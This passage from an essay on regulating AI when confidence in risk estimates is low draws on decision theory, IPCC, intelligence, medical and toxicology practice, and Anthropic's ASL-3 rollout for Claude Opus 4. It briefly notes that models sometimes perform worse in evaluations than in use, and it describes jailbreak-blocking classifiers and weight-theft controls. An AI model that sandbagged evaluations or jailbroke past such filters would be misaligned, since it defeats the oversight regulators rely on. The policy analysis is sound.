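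Hill's theory is the closest formal match to a linked design that depends on stakes. The safety buffers that Caputo and colleagues propose are similar, since they grow with both the possible error and the danger of the tier. Hill's theory also sensibly leaves the confidence ranking, which is about evidence, to experts and the cautiousness coefficient, which is about values, to policymakers.

A second version of the theory is even closer to the investigation form. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) allows a decision-maker to have no preference when confidence falls short of what the stakes require. The decision-maker prefers one option to another only if it does better under every probability in the relevant set. At medium confidence, leaving B without safeguards has an expected loss between 0.55 and 2.08, and safeguards cost 2, so neither option is preferred. A regulator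 could order a review in exactly these cases.

This version also avoids the pointless reviews that simpler linked rules would require. System C has a very wide range but needs safeguards at either of its possible rates, so the regulator would order them immediately.

Richard Bradley, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, worked with Casey Helgeson and Hill to try to apply the theory to reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors grade their confidence in findings as well as stating probabilities (Global Network for Advanced Management, 2017). AI assessors could similarly give two ranges for the same risk, a narrow one held with medium confidence and a wider one held with high confidence. A regulator could then choose between them according to the stakes.

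The theory doesn't specify how much confidence a given level of stakes requires, so it leaves the hardest practical choice open. A regulator also has to judge the stakes before the review, when nobody may know how much harm the system could do. And if experts are overconfident, the range they hold with "high confidence" may still be too narrow.

### Plans that people abandon

All the examples so far involve a single choice. Ambiguity aversion causes more trouble when people learn something and then choose again, as *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows with a variation on Ellsberg's urn.

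A referee looks at the ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the player wins $10. If it isn't, the player bets on black or red. Before the announcement, a maxmin player plans to bet on red, because that plan wins if the ball is yellow or red, which has a 2/3 chance. A plan to bet on black could have as little as a 1/3 chance of winning.

Then the referee announces that the ball isn't yellow. If the player updates every probability in the set, the chance of black is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of red is between 0 and 2/3. Black has the better worst case, so the player abandons the red plan. Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*, and it can cost the player money. A player might pay a small fee to join this game in order to follow the red plan, then switch to black and end up with a bet on black or yellow that was available without the fee.

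A player who foresees the switch can avoid it by not listening to the referee. But this means turning down free information, which looks just as odd. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good showed that, under certain assumptions, free information never makes an expected-utility maximizer worse off on average (recounted in Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation*). A regulator who did the same as the player would refuse to look at a free safety test.

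Eran Hanany and Klibanoff propose a different remedy, in which people update their beliefs so that they keep to their original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that beliefs would then depend on irrelevant past spending. Suppose a player must pay $3 to receive the $10 for a yellow ball. After hearing that the ball isn't yellow, a player who paid would put the chance of red between 1/3 and 2/3 and stay with red. A player who didn't pay would put it between 0 and 2/3 and bet on black. Both have the same information about the ball, and neither bet can recover the $3 the first player spent.

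Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the examples but not the conclusion. No theory can at once allow every attitude to ambiguity, make choices depend only on what can still happen, and guarantee that people keep to their plans, and Siniscalchi would give up the guarantee. On this account, a player avoids the referee because not hearing the announcement is the only way to be sure of betting on red, not because the player is averse to information. If the player could make a binding promise to follow the plan, free information would never hurt.

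Siniscalchi's point suggests a remedy for regulators, who can often make promises that an individual can't. A regulator could publish in advance what it will require after each possible test result and make those requirements difficult to change. The problem also doesn't arise in every case. In the System B example, a regulator who uses the smooth model with a = 0.3, or maxmin with q between 5% and 22%, would still want safeguards after an alarm but not without one.

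Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, prefer theories that only permit people to avoid free evidence over theories that require them to avoid it. Hill's version with gaps seems to fit this preference better than maxmin does, because it often leaves the choice open.

### A mistake or a reasonable attitude?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider ambiguity aversion a mistake. They argue that in ordinary life it is wise to refuse a bet with unknown odds, because the person offering it often knows or controls the odds. People carry this habit into experiments with urns that nobody is manipulating, where it no longer makes sense. They suggest using Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after seeing it fully analyzed. They think people who saw that their choices led them to refuse free information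 would be embarrassed and change their minds.

Siniscalchi accepts the test but points out that some people may see the whole analysis and keep their preferences. Critics can then say that they themselves would choose differently, but not that the choice is irrational by this standard.

The explanation about manipulated odds may support some ambiguity aversion in AI regulation. A developer can influence which tests are run and which results a regulator sees, and models sometimes do worse in evaluations than elsewhere. An unknown accident rate is more worrying when the developer chose not to measure it than when no test exists. This is a reason to find out who controls the evidence, but it doesn't justify applying the same penalty to every wide range of risk estimates.

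In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009), Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler defend ambiguity aversion. They make up two words and ask how likely it is that all cydophines are abordites. A Bayesian must give a number, but any number would be arbitrary. Choosing 50% doesn't help, because giving each possibility equal odds produces different answers depending on how someone divides the possibilities. Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with one another, but someone who is certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy them. Gilboa and colleagues think that rational beliefs also need a justification, and that admitting ignorance can be more rational than acting on an invented probability.

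This is a good argument against treating B's odds of 90 to 10 as exact if an expert gave them only because a form required a number. It is less helpful for choosing a replacement, because an arbitrary set of probabilities is no better justified than a single arbitrary probability. Gilboa and colleagues also concede that some situations may have no perfectly rational choice.

### Tests that widen the range

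A linked design assumes that scrutiny will eventually raise confidence. That assumption can fail because of *dilation*, in which an experiment widens a range of probabilities whatever its result.

Suppose experts are sure that B has a 10% chance of having the high rate. A new test gives a red, amber or green result, each for a third of systems, but nobody knows how the colors relate to danger. B's result is green. If dangerous systems never get green, the chance that B is dangerous is zero. If they always get green, it is 0.1 divided by 1/3, or 30%. The experts' 10% therefore becomes a range from 0 to 30%, and a red or amber result would have given the same range.

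Before the test, B had an expected loss of 1 and needed no safeguards. After it, B's worst expected loss is 0.1 + 9 × 0.3, or 2.8, so a maxmin regulator would order safeguards costing 2 after any of the three results, even though the test provided no useful information.

Pedersen and Wheeler show that dilation can happen only if the evidence leaves open some connection between the test and the thing in question. The range widens here because the experts don't know how to read the test. The figure would stay at 10% if they knew that the colors had nothing to do with danger, and they could calculate a new one if they knew exactly how often dangerous systems got each color. Pedersen and Wheeler therefore reject the critics' claim that dilation proves something is wrong with sets of probabilities.

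Developers may not know how an AI model's behavior in a test relates to its behavior in use. Testing could then go on forever under a rule that requires more tests until the range of risk estimates is narrow. Before counting a test toward such a rule, a regulator should ask what is known about the test's error rates.

More evidence can also leave a range unchanged, a problem Vallinder calls *belief inertia* in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. Suppose the experts start with no idea about q and allow every value between 0 and 100%. The imperfect review then raises an alarm, which is 16 times as likely for a dangerous system as for a safe one. A starting value of 0.1% should rise to 1.6%, but a starting value of 0.01% should rise only to 0.16%, and the range includes even smaller values. After updating, the range still covers everything between 0 and 100%.

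To avoid this problem, *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill, 2019) proposes that when new information arrives, people should keep the judgments they hold with more confidence and give up only those they hold with less. This allows them to learn even if they start from complete ignorance. A regulator could also avoid the problem by stopping when no further test is worth its cost, even if the range hasn't narrowed.

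### Acting on behalf of others

People may refuse a bet simply because they dislike not knowing the odds. But a regulator spends other people's money and exposes other people to danger, so it is less clear that the regulator's own dislike of unknown odds should count.

Across a thousand systems like B, with separate causes for their accident rates, the uncertainty about individual systems would largely cancel out. If the odds of 90 to 10 are right, the systems would together cause about 1,000 units of harm without safeguards. A regulator who judged each one with a = 0.3 would spend 2,000 units on safeguards to prevent that harm, leaving the public worse off on average.

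The uncertainty would not cancel out if all thousand systems had the same unknown flaw, for example because their developers used the same training method. The total harm would then be either 100 units or 9,100. The public could reasonably pay extra to avoid the larger harm, but that may be ordinary risk aversion, a dislike of very large losses that would apply even if the odds were known. A regulator could account for it by giving large losses more weight for every system, however confident the experts are.

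Public officials have a stronger duty than private individuals to justify what they do. Gilboa and colleagues describe a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine will prevent deaths from a virus but can also cause some deaths, and nobody knows either probability. Some babies will probably die whatever the official decides. The official will have to face their parents, and it would be hard to tell them that the decision rested on an arbitrary number.

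This duty supports being open about ignorance, but a regulator can also be open about it under the separate design. If a regulator applies a penalty for ambiguity, Hill's division of work suggests that someone accountable to the public should set its size. Otherwise, experts who widen their ranges to be safe would be making that choice without telling anyone.

### When safeguards have unknown effects

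In the System B example, the cost of safeguards is exactly 2 units, but real safeguards have uncertain effects too. Limits on who can use a model might stop criminals from attacking computer systems, but they might also stop defenders from repairing them.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that B's safeguards cost 1 unit and a 10% chance that they cost 11. The average cost is still 2, but the ambiguity-averse rules now give different answers:

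| Rule | Loss without safeguards | Loss with safeguards | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1.00 | 2.00 | No safeguards |
| Smooth model, a = 0.3 | 3.00 | 4.56 | No safeguards |
| Maxmin, any odds | 9.10 | 11.00 | No safeguards |

Both the smooth model and maxmin led to requiring safeguards when the cost of the safeguards was certain. Ambiguity aversion therefore favors the option with better-known effects, which may be leaving the system as it is. A linked rule that counts doubts about the system but not about the safeguards needs another justification, such as evidence that the worst accidents would be much harder to reverse than the worst effects of the safeguards.

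Hill's patient with conflicting test results is in the same situation. Caution could mean avoiding an invasive treatment that may be unnecessary, or treating a disease that may be dangerous. Gilboa and colleagues describe two common ways to settle such cases. One is to compare the worst cases, as in the table. The other is to keep a default unless there is good reason to depart from it, as doctors do when they follow common practice. For an AI system, the default could be to release it or to hold it back, and the experts' uncertainty is no reason to choose one default over the other.

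## How do other fields treat low confidence in a risk estimate?

Climate scientists, intelligence analysts, doctors and toxicologists wrote rules for handling weak evidence long before AI developers did. They designed these rules differently, and researchers have tested how well some of them work.

### Two scales for climate findings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments but cannot make them act on it. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out how IPCC authors describe uncertainty. A team first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. It then uses both ratings to judge its *confidence* in the finding, on a five-level scale from very low to very high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is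 low, the team reports those two ratings without a confidence level.

*Likelihood* has its own scale, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). Authors use it when they can put a probability on an outcome, and readers may then assume that confidence is at least high unless the authors say otherwise. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to treat confidence as a probability. They also forbid using "about as likely as not" to admit ignorance, since it means the odds are roughly even.

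Estimates of *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, show why a separate confidence scale is useful. The IPCC gave the same likely range, 1.5 to 4.5°C, in 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013. *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* (Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, 2018) points out that the research behind the range grew over those years. A rule that judged confidence only by the width of the range would have missed that growth, which a separate confidence level could reflect.

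The 2013 findings also show that the two scales can be hard to interpret together. One finding, held with high confidence, was that sensitivity was "likely" to be within the range. Another, held with medium confidence, was that it was "very unlikely" to be above 6°C. The first finding leaves a probability of at most about a third for everything outside the range, so it implies, with high confidence, that the chance of a value above 6°C is also at most about a third. The second finding puts the same chance at no more than a tenth, with medium confidence. It is therefore unclear which level of confidence applies to values above 6°C.

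Helgeson and colleagues answer that confidence applies to the probability statement, not the outcome. The evidence is good that the chance is below a tenth and very strong that it is below a third, which makes this finding a real example of Hill's ranking of nested ranges. Authors can therefore raise their confidence without doing any research by giving a wider range. A developer who reports "0 to 10%, high confidence" may have the same evidence as one who reports "1 to 2%, low confidence," so a linked rule that responds to the confidence level would have to specify how precise the estimate must be.

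Reporting confidence separately from the risk estimate works only if doubtful findings reach the reader. The IPCC asks authors to present low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern and to explain why they include them. This keeps reports readable but lets authors decide which doubtful findings governments see. The IPCC partly offsets this by encouraging authors to describe unlikely outcomes with large or irreversible effects.

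### Separate sentences in intelligence reports

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs. The judgment was wrong, and its meaning was unclear. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, note that "high confidence" could have meant a 90% chance that the claim was true, or a chance nearer 60% with most analysts agreeing that the claim was probably correct.

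National Intelligence University (2024) describes how US intelligence agencies tried to communicate uncertainty more clearly. A 2004 law required them to express uncertainty properly. A 2007 directive, ICD 203, required analysts to state their confidence but didn't define confidence, and agencies adopted different criteria for it. Senior readers complained that they couldn't follow assessments that gave a likelihood and a confidence level together. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told the writers of the highest-level briefings to put the two in separate statements.

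The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) then extended this rule to all the agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), the revised ICD 203, forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, "to avoid confusion." For example, a reader could take "We have low confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean that an attack is likely. It is much harder to misread "An attack is unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one source."

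The directive also assigns numbers to words, but they aren't the IPCC's numbers:

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |

Neither scale distinguishes finely among small probabilities, which matter most for catastrophes. The IPCC's lowest term covers 0 to 1%, and the intelligence scale has no term for probabilities below 1%, such as System B's lower accident rate of 0.1%.

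Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences didn't end the confusion, and National Intelligence University suggests that the agencies consider replacing confidence levels altogether. One difficulty is that the same factors, such as the quality of the sources, affect both likelihood and confidence. In the university's example of an imaginary war, an analyst could plausibly say that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow and have moderate confidence in that judgment. The university considers it nonsensical to say that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade and to have low confidence.

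In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden told George W. Bush that a reactor in Syria was, of course, part of a weapons program. But analysts couldn't find the rest of the program, so Hayden could offer the judgment only "with low confidence." Bush's policy allowed a preemptive strike only against an imminent threat, and he decided not to attack. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider such a judgment coherent, because people can be nearly certain of something on general grounds without direct evidence for it.

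The corresponding statement about an AI system would be "almost certainly safe, low confidence." Suppose an assessor calculates a 0.1% chance of serious harm but sees a one-in-ten chance that the whole analysis is flawed. If the risk would be 5% with a flawed analysis, the average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, nearly six times the calculated figure. Under a separate design, the regulator therefore can't simply accept a tiny estimate when the assessor has little confidence in it, and should first ask whether the estimate already allows for the chance of a flawed analysis.

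### Do readers keep the two apart?

Both systems rely on readers to understand likelihood and confidence as different things. Most of the experiments suggest that readers merge them.

Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, tested how readers interpret confidence terms, first with 481 people, including 41 intelligence analysts, and then with another 624. The terms affected where readers placed an estimate more than how wide a range they imagined around it, although a confidence term should mainly affect the range. The analysts also conflated the two.

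IPCC authors tend to read lower confidence as a probability closer to 50%, even though the IPCC's guidance on these terms was written for them. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked them to turn phrases such as "very unlikely, medium confidence" into numerical ranges. Compared with "high confidence," "medium confidence" made the ranges about three percentage points wider, but it also moved both ends toward 50%. Half of the ranges for "likely" with high confidence fell within the official 66–100%, compared with only 18% for "likely" with medium confidence. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* goes further and treats "medium confidence" as broadly equivalent to "more likely than not," which the IPCC's guidance rules out.

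Readers who move doubtful estimates toward 50% are letting confidence affect the level of caution, though nobody chose to link the two. The adjustment raises low estimates and lowers high ones, so a poorly understood system with a high risk estimate would get less caution than a well-understood system with the same estimate. A reader with other information may sensibly discount a shaky estimate, but if the experts have already allowed for the weak evidence, the reader counts that weakness twice. A regulator who wants confidence to affect the requirement would do better to write that link into the rule.

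A word for probability can also change how strong the evidence seems. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared "unlikely" with "there is a small possibility" among 481 UK residents. Both phrases suggested a probability of about 20%, but 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% of those who read "there is a small possibility". In a later experiment, people thought scientists agreed more about a forecast when it was worded as "10–33%" than when it was worded as "unlikely".

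Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, gave people descriptions of military operations and tried several ways of adding numerical ranges, including ranges that varied with the analyst's confidence. The numbers helped people understand the probability phrases but not the confidence levels. In a further experiment with 510 people, Duke explained where the analyst's uncertainty came from, and support for the operation then matched the confidence level more closely.

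Friedman and Zeckhauser report more encouraging results. They divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable opinions differ, and how much further study could change the answer. They gave 223 national security officials three imaginary decisions, such as whether to raid a compound where hostages might be held. Each description included a probability and a sentence on the three parts of confidence, and the researchers varied all four at random. The probability and each part of confidence separately affected the officials' answers.

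Officials rated on a seven-point scale whether decision-makers should gather more information first:

| | Further study could change the assessment | Further study would not change it much |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree substantially | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials were more willing to wait when they could learn something, which roughly fits value-of-information reasoning. But they also wanted to delay when analysts disagreed and more study was unlikely to help, which is harder to defend by that reasoning.

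The experiments don't contradict each other, because Irwin and Mandel asked what people thought the terms meant, while Friedman and Zeckhauser asked what people would do. The officials also read plain descriptions of what the analysts didn't know, rather than a label such as "low confidence." Together with Duke's last experiment, this suggests that a separate design should report the reason for the doubt and whether more work could remove it.

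The search for Osama bin Laden shows why that last question matters. In the fall of 2010, President Obama asked for more information about the compound in Abbottabad where bin Laden might be living. By the following spring, the agencies still didn't know who was inside and had used up their practical ways of finding out. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's account, the reliability of the evidence and the range of opinion had not changed much, but waiting would no longer bring useful information, and Obama ordered the raid.

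### Strong advice on weak evidence

Medical guideline panels have to make recommendations after they grade the evidence, and many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). For guidelines, the GRADE handbook defines certainty as how sure a panel can be that its estimates are good enough to support a recommendation. An estimate with a wide range can therefore be good enough if every value in the range leads to the same advice. System C, for example, needed safeguards at either of its possible accident rates.

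Panels then choose the strength of the recommendation separately. The Endocrine Society's *GRADE Classification of Guideline Recommendations* (2017) shows recommendation strength and evidence grade as a grid. A strong recommendation begins "we recommend" and a conditional one begins "we suggest," and either can be paired with any of four grades of evidence, from high to very low.

In medicine, low confidence in the evidence normally leads to weaker advice. *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, from the guideline-writing platform MAGICapp, discourages strong recommendations when confidence in the important outcomes is low. A conditional recommendation leaves more of the choice to the doctor and the patient, which makes sense because the patient lives with the result. A rule that required more scrutiny of AI when risk judgments are uncertain would do the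 opposite, because low confidence would make the requirement stricter. Leaving the choice to an AI developer would be harder to justify, since much of the harm could fall on other people.

Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, describe five situations in which a panel may still give strong advice on weak evidence:

| What the weak evidence suggests | What else the panel knows | Example | Strong advice |
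|---|---|---|---|
| A treatment helps | The patient's life is in danger | Bleeding in the brain of someone taking warfarin, a blood thinner | Give vitamin K or plasma |
| A treatment or test may help | It is clearly harmful or very costly | Whole-body scans to screen for cancer | Don't scan |
| Two treatments work equally well | One is clearly safer or cheaper | Antibiotics for an early stomach lymphoma linked to bacteria | Use antibiotics first |
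| One of two treatments is harmful | Both work about equally well | Certain blood pressure drugs in pregnancy | Use a different drug |
| A treatment could cause catastrophic harm | Its benefit is modest | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Don't treat |

MAGICapp explains that in these cases a panel would have little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. The first row leads to treating and the last to not treating, but in both, one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. The exceptions also depend on what the panel knows about each side of the choice, as a linked AI rule should.

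Panels often make strong recommendations on low confidence even when none of the exceptions applies. Paul Alexander and colleagues found that 160 of the 289 strong recommendations (55%) in World Health Organization guidelines from 2007 to 2012 rested on low or very low confidence. Juan Brito and colleagues found a similar share in the Endocrine Society's guidelines, 121 of 206, and fewer than a third of the 121 fit one of the five situations. Some of the others were ordinary good practice that nobody would bother to test in a trial, so not every departure is a mistake. Still, these results suggest that exceptions won't restrain experts much if those experts decide when the exceptions apply.

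### Safe doses and uncertainty factors

Toxicologists build low confidence into the limit itself. They usually start from an animal experiment and find the highest dose that caused no observed harm. They then divide that dose by several *uncertainty factors*. Suppose the highest harmless dose in rats is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight per day. A typical calculation divides it by

- 10, because people may be more sensitive than rats
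- 10, because some people are more sensitive than others
- 3, because an important study is missing

The safe daily dose is 10 / (10 × 10 × 3), or about 0.033 mg/kg. The 3 is the rounded square root of 10, which is half of a factor of 10 on a logarithmic scale. The US Environmental Protection Agency often uses 3 when either the standard study of harm before birth or the standard two-generation study of reproduction is missing, and may use 10 when both are missing.

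The last factor is a linked design in its stricter-tier form. With complete data, the limit would be 10 / 100, or 0.1 mg/kg, so the missing study makes the limit three times stricter even though no one has found any new harm. The stricter limit applies at once, and the manufacturer has a reason to pay for the study because doing so can remove the factor. But the study might show that any dose above 2 mg/kg harms rats, and the limit would then fall to 2 / 100, or 0.02 mg/kg.

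The evidence for the factors is uneven. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the overall factor of 100 in 1954, based largely on judgment. Later toxicologists found some biological support for it. They split the factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans into 4 for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and 2.5 for how tissues respond. Small animals clear most chemicals faster for their weight, and the rate per kilogram falls roughly with the fourth root of body weight. A 0.25 kg rat would therefore clear a chemical about (70 / 0.25)^¼, or 4.1, times as fast per kilogram as a 70 kg person. Toxicologists can replace the standard figure with good measurements for a particular chemical when they exist.

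Toxicologists can check the safety factor they apply for missing data by taking chemicals with complete data, leaving out one study and seeing how much the safe dose would have changed. Nobody can do this for AI on a similar scale, because there is no large collection of fully assessed systems whose harms are known. Anyone who sets a safety margin for an AI rule therefore has much less evidence for how large it should be.

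Critics complain that multiplying the factors hides a policy choice, because it raises the level of protection without anyone deciding that the public needs the extra protection or weighing its cost. Suppose each factor of 10 is large enough for 95% of chemicals, the factors are independent, and the true differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Two factors multiplied together are then large enough for 99% of chemicals, and three for 99.8%. The chance of setting the limit too high falls from 1 in 20 with one factor to about 1 in 450 with three, because the worst cases for different factors rarely coincide.

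The final number also mixes different kinds of uncertainty. The factor for missing data reflects ignorance, but the factor for differences between people would be needed even if toxicologists knew everything about a chemical, because some people are more sensitive than others. A reader who sees only 0.033 can't tell how much of the margin more research could remove, or how many people would be harmed at twice that dose. The US National Research Council criticized the second gap in its 2009 report *Science and Decisions*.

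Defenders can fairly reply that the factors are published, so an expert with the full assessment can undo the division. For other readers, the World Health Organization has developed a more open method. Assessors first state what share of the population the dose should protect, against how large an effect, and with what confidence. They then calculate the dose. Policymakers can choose those targets and leave the calculation to toxicologists, which is close to what Hill proposes.

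### Precaution and its risks

The *precautionary principle* extends the toxicologists' approach to threats that nobody can measure well. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed only that where damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The stronger Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists wrote in 1998, says that precautionary measures should be taken even before cause and effect are fully established, and it places the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead with an activity.

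The best argument for the precautionary principle is that a society that waits for proof of harm will tend to act too late. Proof often comes late, the people who profit from a product control much of the research, and some damage can't be repaired. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't complete its ban until 1999. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, so people went on dying from exposures that happened years before the ban.

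In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle, which is that precautions carry risks too. Strict drug trials keep dangerous medicines off the market, but they also keep good medicines from people who are dying. Giving up nuclear power avoids nuclear accidents but may lead to more coal smoke. If the principle forbids any action that might cause serious harm, it forbids the precaution as well, and so it forbids everything. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice new and vivid dangers but overlook others, such as the harm from going without a useful product.

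This is a serious problem for the strong version, but philosophers have offered good replies. Daniel Steel argues that a precaution must be consistent with the principle that recommends it. If the evidence that restricting a product could lead to a catastrophe is as good as the evidence against the product, the principle gives no reason to restrict it. The principle does give guidance when only one option could plausibly lead to catastrophe. Stephen Gardiner would limit worst-case reasoning to cases where people can't assign reliable probabilities, have little to gain beyond what the safe option guarantees, and face an unacceptable outcome if they choose wrongly.

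Sunstein accepts much of this and supports special precautions against catastrophic risks whose probabilities are unknown, as long as regulators also count what the precautions cost. The remaining disagreement is mostly about facts, such as whether delaying is about as dangerous as going ahead.

For a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged that only four were. This is evidence against the claim that regulators often take unnecessary precautions. It is weaker evidence about the total losses from precaution, because no one can list the useful products that companies never developed.

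The European Commission's 2000 guidance on the precautionary principle calls for measures that are proportionate to the protection sought, take account of costs and benefits, and stay open to review as science advances. It also allows regulators to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. Under this approach, low confidence leads to a temporary safeguard and an investigation.

### What goes with each design

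Whether a field reports confidence separately or builds it into the requirement seems to depend mainly on who reads the result. The IPCC writes for governments whose budgets and coastlines differ too much for one margin of safety to suit them all. Intelligence analysts write for officials who must also consider diplomacy and law. Both audiences need the estimate and its uncertainty stated separately, because a writer who built in a margin would be making part of their decision for them. A company or an inspector checking a chemical residue needs a single limit, so whoever sets that limit has to account for the uncertainty beforehand.

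An AI assessment often serves two purposes. The same document may inform a developer's executives and determine whether a rule applies. Toxicology suggests serving both by reporting the unadjusted estimate, the margin added for missing evidence and the resulting requirement on separate lines.

Low confidence counts against whichever side has the burden of proof. In a criminal trial, weak evidence helps the defendant because the state has to prove guilt. When a strike on Syria was proposed, weak evidence counted against attacking. In drug approval, it counts against the company, which must show that its product is safe and works. Since 1996, US pesticide law has made the burden explicit by requiring an extra tenfold margin to protect infants and children unless reliable data show that a different margin would be safe. A linked AI rule similarly places the burden on the developer. Choosing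 where to place the burden means deciding who should bear the consequences of ignorance, and evidence about calibration can't settle that. The case for placing it on the developer is stronger when the developer can produce the missing evidence and other people would suffer the harm.

How far a rule should go depends partly on whether the decision can be reversed. Regulators can relax a food limit if a new study shows it is too strict, so the harm from too large a safety margin is mostly temporary. That supports requiring safeguards when confidence is low, while the study is under way. An air strike can't be undone, and the reactor in Syria was years away from producing material for a weapon, so low confidence was a reason to wait. For a patient with bleeding in the brain, waiting is the irreversible choice. In each case, low confidence supports the option that makes a mistake easier to correct.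 For an AI system, that may be a limited release, a delay or extra safeguards.

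## What happened when Anthropic treated "we cannot rule it out" as a trigger?

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The company's rules called for them because it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed them, although it had not found that it did. This is the fullest test so far of a linked design on real AI systems. Anthropic rewrote the rule nine months later.

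### A rule that asked for evidence of safety

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards. The company called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the baseline and ASL-3 was next. Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined.

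The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed for doubtful test results by keeping a sixfold buffer between the model being tested and the threshold. Anthropic also chose its tests in advance. Version 2.0 dropped both practices in October 2024. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to show how large a buffer should be.

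Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In its 2025 summary of the rule, Anthropic said the higher safeguards applied when models reached the thresholds or "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below ..." A model that experts couldn't judge would therefore get the same safeguards as one they knew to be dangerous. This is the stricter-tier form of the linked design. Anthropic didn't define "sufficiently far" with a number, so its staff still had to decide how much doubt was too much.

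The first policy had made a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help a trigger for stronger safeguards. In Version 2.0, Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint." If a model reached it, Anthropic would evaluate the model further and speed up its work on safeguards, but wouldn't have to apply them yet. Anthropic had concluded that these abilities, at the level it first had in mind, didn't call for ASL-3.

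### What Claude Opus 4 got, and what it cost

Anthropic had determined that the preceding model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, though it warned that models in the near future might. It could not determine this for Opus 4, so it applied ASL-3 immediately and continued testing. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It also ruled out the need for anything stricter than ASL-3. A rule that treats uncertainty as a trigger needs this extra step, because otherwise a model could be moved up through every tier on uncertainty alone.

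The new limits on use covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under ASL-2, Anthropic had trained its models to refuse dangerous requests on these subjects. ASL-3 added *Constitutional Classifiers*, filters that check users' messages and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful content. They were mainly meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, attacks that reliably get past a model's safeguards and extract long sequences of instructions. Anthropic did not design them to block single facts anyone could look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks and planned to retrain the filters on whatever they found.

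A second group of measures protected the model's weights from theft. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorize access to the weights. It also began to limit how quickly data could leave its systems. The weights are very large files, so a thief would need a long time to copy them under this limit, which gives the company a better chance of noticing.

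Anthropic published no figures for the cost of these measures. In 2025 it described the extra computing as "moderate" and acknowledged that the filters would sometimes block legitimate questions. In retrospect, Anthropic (2026) said that it had managed ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost to the company. Both assessments are the company's own, and neither includes the burden on people whose questions were blocked.

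The low cost makes it harder to tell whether a rule about confidence was needed. In the System B example, safeguards that cost 0.05 units were worthwhile even if the accident rate was low, so uncertainty about the rate made no difference. If the cost of the ASL-3 measures was similarly small compared with the harm from a biological attack, expected harm alone could have justified them for Opus 4. The policy may have contributed more by getting the safeguards ready in time. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build increasingly accurate filters, and that applying them early let it refine them before it needed them.

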